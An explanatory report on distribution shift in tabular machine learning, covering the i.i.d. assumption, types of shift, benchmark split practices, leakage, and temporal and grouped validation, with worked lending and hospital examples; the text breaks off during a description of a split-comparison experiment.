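# Train-test distribution shift in tabular machine learning

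## What the i.i.d. assumption says about the rows of a table

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it later has to predict. This report covers distribution shift in tabular machine learning, which trains models to predict one column of a table from the others. Banks use such models to estimate which borrowers will default, and hospitals use them to estimate which patients will return. Most methods for building and scoring these models assume that the rows of the table are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). When that assumption fails, a model's score before deployment can be a poor guide to its performance afterwards.

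A table here has one row per case, say a loan application, and one column per recorded property. The column to predict is the label, written $Y$. The other columns are the features, written $X$ as a group. For a lender, $X$ might hold income, age and the size of the loan, while $Y$ records whether the borrower defaulted. The training rows include their labels, but at deployment the lender knows only $X$ and must predict $Y$.

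Learning theory treats each row as a random draw from a joint distribution, which assigns a probability to every combination of features and label. In the standard setting described in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (Seldin, 2025), a learner receives $n$ labelled rows drawn i.i.d. from a fixed but unknown distribution, uses them to produce a prediction rule, and applies the rule to new rows from the same distribution. The training rows come from the training distribution $P$, and the rows in actual use come from the deployment distribution $Q$. The standard setting assumes that $Q = P$. Distribution shift is any difference between the two.

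### Dependence without change, and change without dependence

Independence means that no row carries information about any other. Formally, the joint probability of all the rows is the product of their separate probabilities. Identical distribution means that every row, including rows not yet collected, is drawn from the same distribution. Either property can fail while the other holds.

Rows in a table of hospital admissions are not independent when the same patient appears more than once. In *Impact of HbA1c Measurement on Hospital Readmission Rates*, Strack, DeShazo and colleagues (2014) studied readmission within 30 days, using ten years of diabetic admissions to 130 American hospitals and hospital networks. They found 101,766 admissions, but some patients had several. Their logistic regression required independent observations, so they kept only each patient's first admission. They also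 dropped admissions that ended in death or discharge to a hospice, which left 69,984 rows. A patient's second admission resembles the first because it concerns the same person, with the same chronic illnesses. The two rows would be dependent even if the hospitals and their patients had not changed in the ten years and every row, taken alone, followed the same distribution.

Now suppose that a lender opens branches in a new region. The new applicants are strangers to one another and to the old customers, so independence may hold perfectly well. Their incomes and their habits of repayment differ from those of the old customers all the same, and $Q$ is no longer $P$. Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, collected 15 prediction tasks with shifts of roughly this kind, in which the training and test rows differ by geographic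 region, school, type of health insurance or, for one set of home-equity loans, an outside estimate of the borrower's risk. They describe the whole population as a mixture of domains, each with its own distribution $P_d$:

$$P = \sum_d p_d P_d, \qquad Q = \sum_d q_d P_d .$$

The weights $p_d$ and $q_d$ are the shares of domain $d$ in training and in deployment. The lender's new region is a domain with $p_d = 0$ and $q_d > 0$. In a milder shift, training and deployment contain the same domains in different proportions.

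Sometimes the model itself causes the change. Seldin gives the example of a model that predicts congestion on a network link. If engineers reroute traffic based on its predictions, the congestion moves elsewhere and the predictions become wrong.

### Exchangeability

Much of what people do with held-out data needs less than i.i.d. rows. A sequence of rows is exchangeable if reordering the rows leaves their joint distribution unchanged. In the notation of Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, the rows $Z_1, \dots, Z_n$ are exchangeable if, for every permutation $\sigma$ of the indices,

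$$(Z_1, \dots, Z_n) \overset{d}{=} (Z_{\sigma(1)}, \dots, Z_{\sigma(n)}),$$

where the sign in the middle denotes equality in distribution. Independent rows from one distribution are always exchangeable. The converse is false, because exchangeable rows must be identically distributed but may depend on one another.

Angelopoulos and colleagues illustrate this with two variables that each take the value 0 or 1. The pairs (0,1) and (1,0) each have probability 3/8, and (0,0) and (1,1) each have probability 1/8. Swapping the two variables doesn't change these probabilities, so the variables are exchangeable. Each variable equals 1 with probability 1/2, but when the first is 1, the probability that the second is also 1 drops to $(1/8)/(1/2) = 1/4$, so they are not independent.

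Vovk (2020), in *Testing randomness*, calls the i.i.d. assumption the hypothesis of randomness and treats exchangeability as a weaker hypothesis. He notes that the performance guarantees of mainstream machine learning are proved under the hypothesis of randomness. Some methods need only exchangeability, such as conformal prediction, which adds a margin of error to the output of any model.

The distinction matters because analysts usually hold out test data at random. According to *Beyond IID* (2026), which introduced BeyondArena, a benchmark of 142 tabular datasets, a random split strictly requires only that training and test rows be exchangeable. A random shuffle makes the rows of any table exchangeable, however they arose. If hospital admissions are sorted by patient, for example, neighbouring rows tend to be alike. Shuffling them makes every order equally likely, though two rows from the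 same patient are as dependent as before. The more important question is whether rows that arrive after deployment are exchangeable with those in the table, and shuffling the table has no effect on that.

### What a held-out score is worth under the assumption

When the assumption does hold, it gives a great deal. Take a finished classifier and $n$ held-out rows that played no part in its training. Let $Z_i$ be 1 if the classifier is right on row $i$ and 0 if it is wrong. The held-out accuracy $\hat a$ is the average of the $Z_i$, and the true accuracy $a$ is the probability of a correct prediction on a fresh row from $P$. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of bounded independent variables, bounds the chance that the two differ by $\varepsilon$ or more:

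$$\Pr\left(|\hat a - a| \ge \varepsilon\right) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

Setting the right-hand side equal to a tolerated failure probability $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives the margin of error:

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

With 10,000 held-out rows and 95% confidence, $\delta$ is 0.05 and $\ln 40 \approx 3.69$. Dividing by 20,000 and taking the square root gives 0.0136, or about 1.4 percentage points. A classifier that scores 85% on those rows therefore has a true accuracy between about 83.6% and 86.4%, with 95% confidence. This margin does not depend on the type of classifier, the number of columns or the shape of $P$. It shrinks with the square root of the number of rows, so it is 4.3 points for 1,000 rows and 0.7 points for 40,000.

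That figure depends on three conditions. One, which is unrelated to shift, is that the classifier must be fixed before anyone looks at the held-out rows. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) derives the bound by fixing a classifier and then treating its errors on the held-out rows as i.i.d. If an analyst tries 100 classifiers on the same 10,000 rows and keeps the best, any of the 100 could look better than it is by chance. Adding up their failure probabilities replaces $\ln(2/\delta)$ with $\ln(200/\delta)$, and the margin widens to about 2.0 points.

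The next condition is independence, which the proof needs to bound the expected value of $e^{\lambda \sum_i (Z_i - a)}$ for a positive number $\lambda$. This exponential is a product with one factor per row. When the rows are independent, the expectation of the product equals the product of the expectations, each of which is at most $e^{\lambda^2/8}$. Choosing $\lambda = 4\varepsilon$ then yields the factor $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$ for an error in one direction, and the 2 in front covers both directions. Seldin warns that without independence the held-out average may approach the true value more slowly or not at all.

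Suppose that the 10,000 held-out rows are four visits each from 2,500 patients, and that the classifier is either right on all four of a patient's visits or wrong on all four. The table then contains 2,500 independent outcomes, each copied four times. Putting $n = 2{,}500$ into the formula gives a margin of 2.7 points, twice the margin for $n = 10{,}000$. A patient's real visits are less alike than copies, so the true margin would usually fall between the two.

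The remaining condition is that the held-out rows come from the distribution on which the classifier will be used. The inequality does not involve $Q$. A million held-out rows would shrink the margin to 0.14 points, but only around the accuracy under $P$. If borrowers in the lender's new region repay differently, the accuracy there can lie well outside that margin.

Seldin shows that the same bound also covers rows drawn at random without replacement from a fixed list, even though such draws depend on one another. Suppose a hospital has 200,000 old records that played no part in training, and it tests a finished model on 10,000 of them chosen at random. With 95% confidence, the measured accuracy is within 1.4 percentage points of the model's accuracy on all 200,000. The bound holds even if some patients have several records, because it concerns accuracy on the list itself. This is enough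 for an audit of past cases, but a hospital that wants to know how the model will do on next year's patients needs some further reason to think that they resemble the list.

### Covariate, label and concept shift

A joint distribution can change in many ways, and the usual classification comes from factorising it. González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023), in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, start from the two equivalent forms

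$$P(X,Y) = P(X)\,P(Y \mid X) = P(Y)\,P(X \mid Y).$$

Here $P(X)$ is the distribution of the features, and $P(Y \mid X)$ is the distribution of the label for given features. $P(Y)$ gives the proportion of each label value, and $P(X \mid Y)$ is the distribution of the features among rows with a given label.

In covariate shift, $P(X)$ changes while $P(Y \mid X)$ stays the same. For example, different people apply, but people with the same features behave as before. In label shift, $P(Y)$ changes while $P(X \mid Y)$ stays the same, as when more people default but defaulters have the same mix of features as before. In concept shift, $P(Y \mid X)$ changes, so people with the same features behave differently. These names vary between papers. González and colleagues prefer "prior probability shift" for label shift and also list "target shift" and "class-prior change", while some papers call concept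 shift a "Y|X shift".

Which factorisation is more natural depends on whether the features cause the label or the label causes the features. If the features cause the label, $P(X)$ can plausibly change while the mechanism $P(Y \mid X)$ stays the same. If the label causes the features, as a disease causes symptoms, $P(Y)\,P(X \mid Y)$ fits better. An influenza outbreak raises the share of patients with influenza, $P(Y)$, but the symptoms of influenza, $P(X \mid Y)$, stay the same.

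A lending example illustrates the three shifts. Half of a lender's applicants have a high income, and 5% of them default. The other half have a low income, and 25% of them default. The overall default rate is $0.5 \times 5\% + 0.5 \times 25\% = 15\%$. The lender's model has learned these rates exactly, so it assigns a default probability of 5% to high-income applicants and 25% to low-income applicants. A year later, the overall default rate is 21%.

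The lender may have attracted poorer customers without anyone's behaviour changing, which would be covariate shift. If the low-income share rises to 80%, the rate becomes $0.2 \times 5\% + 0.8 \times 25\% = 21\%$.

Alternatively, the mix of applicants may stay the same while low earners' finances worsen and their default rate rises to 37%. This is concept shift, and it makes the overall default rate $0.5 \times 5\% + 0.5 \times 37\% = 21\%$.

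Label shift here raises the default rate from 15% to 21% but keeps the income mix the same among defaulters and among those who repay. In the original data, $0.125/0.15 = 83.3\%$ of defaulters had a low income, as did $0.375/0.85 = 44.1\%$ of those who repaid. Of 1,000 new applicants, 210 default, 175 of them with a low income and 35 with a high one. The other 790 repay, about 349 with a low income and 441 with a high one. The default rate is then $175/524$, or 33.4%, among low earners and $35/476$, or 7.3%, among high earners.

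| | Low-income share | Default, high income | Default, low income | Overall default | Average prediction of the old model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50% | 5% | 25% | 15% | 15% |
| Covariate shift | 80% | 5% | 25% | 21% | 21% |
| Concept shift | 50% | 5% | 37% | 21% | 15% |
| Label shift | 52.4% | 7.3% | 33.4% | 21% | 15.5% |

Label shift has changed the default rate within both bands, although it is defined only in terms of $P(Y)$ and $P(X \mid Y)$. This follows from Bayes' rule, since $P(Y \mid X)$ is proportional to $P(X \mid Y)\,P(Y)$. González and colleagues point out that $P(Y \mid X)$ changes, perhaps unexpectedly, even though what it means to belong to a class does not.

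Under covariate shift, the model's probabilities are still correct, and the lender mainly needs to set aside more money for losses. Importance weights, which make some training rows count for more, can help if a less perfect model had fitted low earners badly. Under label shift, the probabilities are too low in both bands, but the lender can correct them with a known formula after estimating the new overall rate. Under concept shift, the new applications look exactly like the old ones, so the lender can detect the rise from 25% to 37% only from new repayment records for low earners.

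Accuracy would not distinguish the three shifts. With a 50% cut-off for turning probabilities into yes-or-no predictions, the model predicts repayment for everybody, and its accuracy falls from 85% to 79% whichever shift occurred. Gardner and colleagues use the term "shift gap" for a fixed model's out-of-distribution accuracy minus its in-distribution accuracy, which is −6 points in all three cases. Default stays below 50% in both income bands throughout, so predicting repayment is still the most accurate choice that income alone allows, and the gap does not mean that a better classifier was available.

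Gardner and colleagues hold that almost all real shifts are an unknown mixture of the three types. They use "label shift" for any change in $P(Y)$, which would include every shift in the table, though they acknowledge that the term usually has a narrower meaning. Even the strict definitions can overlap. If the features fully determine the label, changing only the proportions of the labels alters $P(X)$ but leaves both $P(Y \mid X)$ and $P(X \mid Y)$ the same, so the change is both covariate shift and label shift. González and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by requiring that $P(X \mid Y)$ also change before they call a shift covariate shift.

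### Three families of tabular model

Gradient-boosted decision trees (GBDTs) have long been the default choice for tables. A decision tree sorts rows by a series of thresholds, such as whether income is below 30,000, and gives the same output to all rows that end in the same leaf. Boosting adds up many small trees. The program fits one tree, works out where the current sum still errs, fits the next tree to those errors, and adds a scaled-down version of it to the sum. After $M$ rounds the prediction is

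$$F_M(x) = F_0 + \eta \sum_{m=1}^{M} f_m(x),$$

where $F_0$ is a constant starting value, $f_m$ is the tree from round $m$ and $\eta$ is a small step size. XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost are the usual programs.

A multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a plain neural network that turns the features of a row into a list of numbers and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a constant to each result and applies a simple nonlinear function, often one that replaces negative values with zero. Training gradually adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a measure of prediction error. *Beyond IID* compares several models, including RealMLP and TabM, two recent networks that build on this design. In their ordinary form, MLPs and boosted trees both minimise the average loss over the training rows. The reason for minimising this average is that, under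 the i.i.d. assumption, it estimates the expected loss under $P$.

Tabular foundation models, by contrast, do not train on the user's table. Their developers train one network in advance on a very large number of artificial tables. For TabPFN, the best-known family, *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes a training loop that repeatedly draws a synthetic dataset, has the network predict held-out rows, and adjusts the network. An analyst then gives the trained network the labelled training rows together with the unlabelled new rows. A single pass through the network approximates $p(y \mid x, D)$, the probability of each label given the new row's features $x$ and the whole training table $D$. This moves computation from training to prediction. *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data* (2026) notes that the computation for attention,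 the step that relates rows to one another, grows with the square of the number of training rows. The original TabPFN handled only 1,000 rows and 100 features, while the September 2026 release handles a million rows and 6,000 features, according to Prior Labs' report on that release, *TabPFN-3.5* (2026).

*Closing the Context Gap* (2026) observes that boosted trees outperformed standard deep learning on tables for years, but that foundation models now often match or beat them. Foundation models lead on benchmarks with i.i.d. rows, but the order is less settled elsewhere. Prior Labs rank TabPFN-3.5 first overall on BeyondArena, yet tuned ensembles of MLPs still score highest on the datasets whose test rows come from later dates or from unseen groups, such as new hospitals. Dataset size may explain part of that lead, since many of the datasets with later test dates are also very large. On tables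 of up to 100,000 rows, TabPFN-3.5 matches the best of the older models on both kinds of task.

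## Why the assumption is rarely tested

Until recently, almost all rankings of tabular models came from random splits, in which researchers held out some rows of an existing table at random and scored each model on them. These scores don't measure how well a model performs when $Q$ differs from $P$. Researchers relied on random splits partly out of habit, but many public tables also lack the dates and identifiers needed for a different test.

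### Random splits in benchmarks

*TabReD* (Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues, 2024) examined 100 datasets from benchmarks for tabular models. Eleven had leakage, meaning the evaluation gave models information they would not have in use. Leakage can come from near-duplicate rows, mistakes in preparing the data or the split itself. One of the eleven datasets records an electricity market over time. After a random split, most test rows have training rows from just before and just after them, so a model can score well by copying the labels of neighbouring rows.

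Rubachev and colleagues then set aside the datasets with leakage or other faults, such as an untraceable source. Of the rest, 53 were collected over a period of time and might therefore drift, but only 15 of these had timestamps. They did not measure drift in the 53, and the 38 without timestamps cannot be checked by date. In TabZilla, a popular benchmark of 36 datasets, 12 might drift and none has timestamps. Published comparisons used random splits even where the dependence on time was obvious, as with flight delays and bike rentals. TabReD has eight industrial datasets with timestamps, on which models rank differently under a split by date than under a random split.

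Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) excluded tasks unsuited to a random split from *TabArena*, a public leaderboard whose maintainers add new models and correct faults as they find them. They reviewed 1,053 datasets and kept the 51 that met this and their other conditions. None of TabReD's eight datasets met them all. They wanted to begin with what they considered the most common kind of tabular problem, and explicitly left temporal and grouped data for later. Considering whether a random split made sense for each dataset was more careful than the usual practice, but a high place on the leaderboard is still evidence only about i.i.d. tasks.

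BeyondArena extended TabArena in 2026 with tasks that use temporal and grouped splits. It runs on TabArena's software, and its curators reconsidered datasets that TabArena had rejected as non-i.i.d. Their paper *Beyond IID* states that earlier benchmarks often treated all data as i.i.d. when the application did not justify it.

### What published files leave out

Many of these datasets come from OpenML, a repository to which anyone can upload a table. Tschalzev, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *Unreflected Use of Tabular Data Repositories Can Undermine Research Quality*, describe what happens when researchers download such tables without inspecting them. Some columns, such as row identifiers or a second version of the label, should never be used as features. OpenML lets uploaders mark these columns as ignored, but many datasets have missing or incomplete marks. Tschalzev and colleagues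 found three leaking datasets in a well-known 2022 benchmark by Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux, beyond those Rubachev and colleagues had reported. When they removed the leaking columns, every model scored lower, and the ranking of the models often changed.

Deleting an identifier prevents that kind of leakage, but it also stops analysts from grouping related rows. Strack and colleagues could keep one admission per diabetic patient only because their records identified the patient for each admission. Without that column, the admissions would look unrelated, and nobody could hold out whole patients. Deleting dates likewise prevents leakage but makes it impossible to split the data by time. Tschalzev and colleagues suggest that repositories store non-predictive columns separately from the features, which would let analysts split by patient or date without giving those columns to the model.

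If a file has no dates, row order can sometimes replace them, because many organisations append new cases at the end. Shuffling the file destroys this evidence by making the rows exchangeable, as Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021) note in *Retrain or not retrain*. A test of row order checks whether the actual order is unusual among all possible orders. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate will flag a shuffled file at most 5% of the time, however strong the original drift was.

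Suppose a lender's file lists 500 loans from one year, with 50 defaults, followed by 500 loans from the next year, with 100 defaults. If the rows were in random order, the first half would contain about 75 of the 150 defaults, with a standard deviation of 5.6. The actual count of 50 is more than four standard deviations lower, so the drift is easy to detect. Once someone shuffles the file, the first half will contain between 64 and 86 defaults about 95% of the time. The file still mixes two years with different default rates, but the row order no longer shows which loan belongs to which year.

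### Labels that arrive too late

Testing the assumption directly requires rows from $Q$, which do not exist when the model is built. Their features become available with the first new applicants, but their labels, which are needed to detect concept shift, may take years to arrive.

*Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress* (Hand, 2006) illustrates the delay with records of 92,258 customers who took out 24-month loans from a large British bank between 1993 and 1997. Hand used every second customer among the first 5,000 to train a decision tree and a linear discriminant analysis, a method from 1936 that separates classes by a weighted sum of the features. He then tested both on the customers he had skipped and on every second customer after that, up to the 60,000th. The tree's errors were less costly at first, but its advantage had faded by about the 40,000th customer.

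The bank could not have used the tree any earlier, because it had to wait 24 months to learn which of the first 5,000 customers had repaid in full. By then it was considering roughly its 40,000th customer, so the tree would have entered service just as its advantage disappeared. This example covers one bank and one pair of models, so it shows that such a delay can matter but not how often it does. The bank learns of some defaults sooner, but a sample that included them and left out the unfinished loans would contain too many defaulters. The bank never obtains labels for the applicants it rejected.

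Delays of this length are normal in lending. Gayler (2006), a credit-scoring consultant, wrote in *Comment* that the oldest training data are commonly three years old when a lender starts using a model. The lender then commonly uses the model for another three years, so some training rows are six years old by the end.

The same thing can happen in hiring. In *Comment*, Stine (2006) describes helping a company predict which job applicants would succeed, and having to wait two years to learn which employees had. The usual validation confirmed the model's findings for the population in the data, but the model was a disappointment when the company used it. By then, the economy and the applicants had changed. The company had also rearranged its application form to emphasise the questions that the model had identified as important, which probably changed what the answers measured.

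### How often clinical models face new patients

Developers can sometimes test the assumption without waiting for new outcomes. A hospital with ten years of records can hold out the last two, whose outcomes it already knows, or ask another hospital for data. Medicine has the best counts of how often models are tested this way, because reviewers there regularly record whether a model has had an external validation, usually a test on patients from another place or period.

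*Number of Publications on New Clinical Prediction Models* (Arshi, Wynants and colleagues, 2025) screened a random sample of 10,660 medical articles from 1995 to 2020. It found 109 that developed a regression model to predict a health outcome, and 14 of these (12.8%) reported an external validation. Among the articles with internal validation, which reuses the development data, eight split the data randomly and one split it by date. The paper estimates that nearly 250,000 articles developing clinical prediction models of all kinds had appeared by 2024.

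The share of models that are externally validated has hardly risen over time. *Trends in the conduct and reporting of clinical prediction model development* (Yang, Kors and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 579 models built from electronic health records. The original papers reported external validation for 10% of the models from 2009 to 2014 and 12% of those from 2015 to 2019. Yang and colleagues counted a validation as external only if it used a different database, so a test on later patients from the same database counted as internal.

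That difference in definition matters because many external validations use data only from the site where the model was developed. The review *Prediction Models for Maternal and Offspring Short‐ and Long‐Term Outcomes* covers 103 models for women who had diabetes in pregnancy. Twelve had an external validation, and nine of those used patients from a different period at the same centre. *Machine learning approaches for risk prediction in aortic dissection* reports external validation in 7 of 40 studies, only two of which tested a model on patients from another hospital or region. Testing on a later period can reveal changes over time, but a model that passes may still fail where doctors record or treat the disease differently.

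External validation is more common in some fields. *End-of-life prognostic models in advanced cancer* reports that 46% of the models in that field have been externally validated. Most of this work covers only a few models, and the Palliative Prognostic Index alone has 16 validation studies in ten countries.

Outsiders often could not run the test even if they had suitable patients. Only 37 of the 109 articles in Arshi and colleagues' sample presented the final model. Yang and colleagues found that fewer than one model in five came with the list of medical codes that defined its outcome, so other hospitals would have to guess which patients counted as cases. Arshi and colleagues suggest that funding agencies may add to the problem by favouring new models over evaluating old ones.

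### Rewards for small gains

Hand's loan example was part of a broader criticism of classifier research. He suspected that the assumption of one distribution for training and future cases was "perhaps more often incorrect than correct". If so, he argued, many of the reported improvements would not carry over to practical use.

To show how small those improvements were, Hand took ten public datasets at random and compared discriminant analysis with the best published result he could find for each. On the Segmentation dataset, always predicting the most common class gave a baseline error of 76.0%, compared with 8.3% for discriminant analysis and 1.4% for the best method. Discriminant analysis therefore achieved $(76.0 - 8.3)/(76.0 - 1.4)$, or 91%, of the best method's improvement over the baseline, and it achieved at least 85% on all ten datasets. Hand argued that the remaining improvement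 comes from fine details of the training distribution, which are less likely to persist than its main features. He also warned that when everyone uses the same public datasets, some methods will do well on them by chance, and that this problem grows as the collection becomes more popular.

Friedman (2006), in *Comment*, agreed about drift and weak comparisons but denied that progress was an illusion. On the Segmentation data, discriminant analysis makes nearly six times as many errors as the best method. A post office whose software misreads twice as many postcodes pays twice as much to handle the misdirected letters. Friedman also saw no reason for newer methods to be more fragile, since most have a setting that limits how closely they fit the training data. Analysts usually choose that setting by cross-validation, in which each part of the training data serves in turn as the test set. Under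 drift, he noted, cross-validation gives overly optimistic scores and favours models that fit the old data too closely, so an untested assumption can also lead to a worse choice of model.

Stine wanted more evidence from real applications that complex models fail. Hand replied in *Rejoinder* (2006) that someone would respond to any single example by building an even more elaborate model that allowed for the drift. He was concerned about analysts who use standard tools because they do not know that drift is coming. He accepted that methods for handling drift existed, but doubted that many people built them into their classifiers, since refining a familiar model is easier.

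Hand's preference for simple models has not held up well. On TabReD's splits by date, boosted trees and MLPs gave the best average results. His warning about shared datasets has more support. Tschalzev and colleagues retrained a plain MLP on TabZilla's datasets, using five-fold cross-validation to choose among 100 combinations of settings, and it outranked all 18 models in the original results. At least five later papers had compared their new methods only with those original results, so better tuning alone could have made a new method look like an advance. Their study was limited to i.i.d. learning, so even the corrected comparison tests models only on rows from the training distribution.

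Leaderboards can also reward luck. Erickson and colleagues consider a new model worth publishing if it beats the others on at least one dataset in TabArena-Lite, a cheaper version of TabArena with one train-test split per dataset. Suppose that a new model is exactly as good as the 16 already there, and that chance alone decides the winner on each of the 51 datasets. The new model wins any given dataset with probability 1/17, and its probability of winning at least one is

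$$1 - \left(\tfrac{16}{17}\right)^{51} \approx 95\%.$$

Erickson and colleagues have a reason for their lenient standard, since they found that models that rank poorly on average can still improve an ensemble. But a researcher can meet this standard without testing the model on data from a later period or a new site.

### What random splits are good for

A random split is the right test for some uses. *Beyond IID* gives the example of two analysts working with the same table of transactions. Alice wants to find past frauds that nobody has investigated. Her unlabelled transactions come from the same historical pool as her labelled ones, so a random split matches her task, and a split by date would underestimate her model's performance. Bob wants to stop new frauds as they happen. He needs a split by date, because a random split would favour models that exploit information from the future.

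Random splits also make comparisons less noisy. For its smaller datasets, TabArena divides the rows into three parts, uses each part once as the test set, and repeats this ten times with new random divisions. Every row is a test row ten times, so no model wins because of one lucky division. Some luck remains because all 30 test sets come from the same table. By contrast, a table has only one most recent year to test on, and if that year was unusual, it can decide the comparison.

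The assumption is also more plausible in some fields. Friedman expected drift to be a greater problem in finance and consumer behaviour than in science and engineering, where the laws governing a system tend to be more stable. Hand thought this difference might explain part of his disagreement with Friedman.

Finally, nobody can calculate a shift gap without the in-distribution accuracy, which a random split provides.

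## Splitting the data to match the intended use

A held-out score estimates how well a model will perform on new rows that relate to the training data in the same way as the held-out rows. An analyst should therefore first state which rows the model will be used on, then hold out rows that relate to the remaining data in the same way. The rows in use may come from next year, from people or places missing from the table, or from the same pool as the training rows. *Evaluating machine learning models in non-standard settings* (Hornung, Nalenz and colleagues, 2023) gives this rule for data that are not i.i.d. It adds that the training rows in each split should represent the full dataset, because the analyst will build the final model on all of it.

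The right split depends on how the model will be used as well as on the table. Alice and Bob, the two fraud analysts, could have identical files, but Alice would still need a random split and Bob a split by date. A random split suits Alice because her unlabelled rows are scattered among the labelled ones. This holds even though her transactions are not independent, since one customer may make many of them.

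### Random, temporal and grouped splits

A random split holds out rows at random. A temporal split needs a date column, and all its test rows come strictly later than its training rows. A grouped split needs an identifier and keeps all rows with the same identifier on one side, so that no patient, customer or hospital appears in both parts. Of the 142 datasets in BeyondArena, 103 have random splits, 21 temporal and 18 grouped, according to *Beyond IID*.

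A hospital network that wants to predict readmissions might need any of them:

| Rows the model will meet | Rows to hold out |
|---|---|
| Old admissions with a missing outcome | Random admissions |
| Next year's admissions, including returning patients | The latest year |
| Past patients who are missing from the table | All admissions of some patients |
| Admissions at a hospital outside the network | All admissions at some hospitals |
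| Next year's first-time patients | The latest year, without patients who appear earlier |

If a hospital will use the model on returning patients, the same patient can appear in both the training and test data. This isn't leakage, because the hospital will have the patient's earlier records when it makes the new prediction. If the model is meant for first-time patients, the same overlap would give it an advantage in testing that it won't have in use.

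Some datasets have both dates and groups, and either kind of split may be reasonable. *Beyond IID* points out that a temporal split does not remove the groups and a grouped split does not stop the data from changing over time. When the intended use is uncertain, the harder split is usually safer because overestimating performance generally causes more trouble than underestimating it, as Hornung and colleagues note.

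In some grouped tasks, all rows in a group share one label. For example, a bank may use all of a customer's transactions to decide whether the customer is a fraudster. In others, each row has its own label, as when a model predicts the outcome of every admission at a new hospital.

How the analyst should handle the group identifier column depends on whether labels apply to individual rows or whole groups. If each row has its own label, BeyondArena deletes the identifier so that models cannot memorise particular groups. If the whole group has one label, it replaces the identifier with 50 summaries of the group's rows, such as the average or latest value of a column. Computing these summaries requires all of the group's rows to be available at prediction time. If a bank has to decide after a customer's third transaction, testing a model on summaries of the customer's full history would inflate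 its score.

### How much a random split can leak

Suppose that a table has ten admissions for every patient, and an analyst assigns each row to the test set with probability 0.2. The patient behind a given test row is absent from the training data only if the other nine admissions also land in the test set. The probability of this is

$$0.2^9 \approx 5.1 \times 10^{-7},$$

or about 5 in 10 million. With 10,000 patients, the test set would have about 20,000 rows, and the expected number from patients absent from training would be 0.01. The score would therefore contain almost no information about new patients. With $m$ rows per patient the probability is $0.2^{m-1}$, which is still only 4% for three rows and 20% for two.

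This overlap inflates the score more when a patient's other rows reveal more about the label. In the extreme case, the label never varies within a group, and a model that recognises the group can copy its label. The musk dataset comes close to this. It lists many possible shapes of each molecule, and the label records whether the molecule smells of musk. When *Beyond IID* replaced the grouped split with a random one, almost all of the six models tested had zero error.

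The ranking of the models changed too. Kendall's τ measures the agreement between two rankings and runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical orders. The τ between the rankings from the grouped and random splits was 0.60 on musk and 0.49 on a dataset of program running times. Ignoring ties, about one pair of models in five changed order on musk, and about one in four on the other dataset. The maintainers chose these two datasets as examples, so the results show how large the distortion can be but not how large it usually is.

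Rows close together in time can leak information between training and test sets, as rows from the same patient can. If a table has one row per hour and a random 20% of rows are used for testing, both neighbours of a test row are also in the test set only $0.2^2 = 4\%$ of the time. The other 96% of test rows have a training row from an hour before or after. *Time-Aware Validation of Machine Learning Fuel Consumption Models* (2026) used fuel records taken every second on a Canadian coast guard ship. It compared six models on random and chronological splits, with 80% of the rows for training each time. Under random splits, every model scored about as well on test rows as on training rows. Under the chronological split, the two scores differed sharply for ensembles of trees. A small difference between training and test scores on a random split is therefore weak evidence that a model will work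 on later data.

Another example comes from *Aeolus* (2025), a dataset of flight delays. Its main measure is AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen delayed flight a higher score than a randomly chosen punctual one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. Across seven models, AUC averaged 0.057 higher with a random split than with a temporal split. An MLP's AUC was 0.600 with the temporal split and 0.645 with the random split, although its accuracy was 69% with both.

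*Aeolus* attributes the increase to leakage from the future. But random test rows also come from the same months as the training rows, so some of the increase may reflect the absence of drift rather than copying from neighbouring rows. Either way, an airline that wants to predict future delays should use the lower figure.

### Choosing the test period

For a temporal split, the analyst must also choose the length of the test period. *Beyond IID* sets it to the time until new labels arrive or the user would refit the model. If Bob refits his fraud model every month, he should test it on one month of transactions. A year-long test would include predictions from a model much older than any he would use.

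A single test month may be unusual, so BeyondArena moves the cut-off back one period at a time and trains on everything before it. With 24 months of data, Bob could train on the first 23 and test on the last, then train on the first 22 and test on the 23rd, and so on. BeyondArena never trains on less than half of the original rows, on the grounds that such a short history would not represent the application. If Bob's transactions are spread evenly, this rule allows 12 test months.

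A split by date can still leak future information into training if labels arrive late. Hand's bank had to wait two years for the outcome of a 24-month loan, so on 1 January 1997 it would have had complete outcomes only for loans made before 1 January 1995. If an analyst trains a model on all loans made up to the end of 1996 and tests it on loans from 1997, the training data include complete outcomes for 1995 and 1996 loans that the bank did not yet have.

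The remedy is to leave a gap, or embargo, between the training and test periods. *MarathonTS* (2026), a benchmark of synthetic time series, uses a gap of one week (168 hours). This equals both the longest delay before a label is complete and the longest history used by any feature, so no test row uses information from the training period. A second one-week gap precedes the validation period. Together the gaps remove 336 of the 10,000 hours of data, leaving 5,000 for training and 2,332 each for validation and testing. Hand's bank would need a gap of two years, which would remove much more data.

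BeyondArena also checked, for every temporal dataset, whether each feature would have been available at prediction time, and removed features or rows where necessary. Even rescaling a column can leak information if the analyst computes the column's average from the whole table, including the test rows. *MarathonTS* calculates all such statistics from the training period alone.

### Comparing models on random and later rows

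Rubachev and colleagues tested whether the choice of split affects which model looks best. For each of TabReD's eight datasets, they made three temporal splits by sliding a window along the timeline. They also made three random splits with the same numbers of training, validation and test rows. Equal sizes matter because a model trained on fewer rows usually does worse, whatever their dates.

The experiment compared XGBoost, a plain MLP, MLP-PLR and TabR-S. MLP-PLR is an MLP that first converts each number into a set of sine and cosine values, and TabR-S makes predictions by looking up similar training rows. Each model was trained with 15 random seeds on each of three splits of each type, which gives 45 results per model and type of split.

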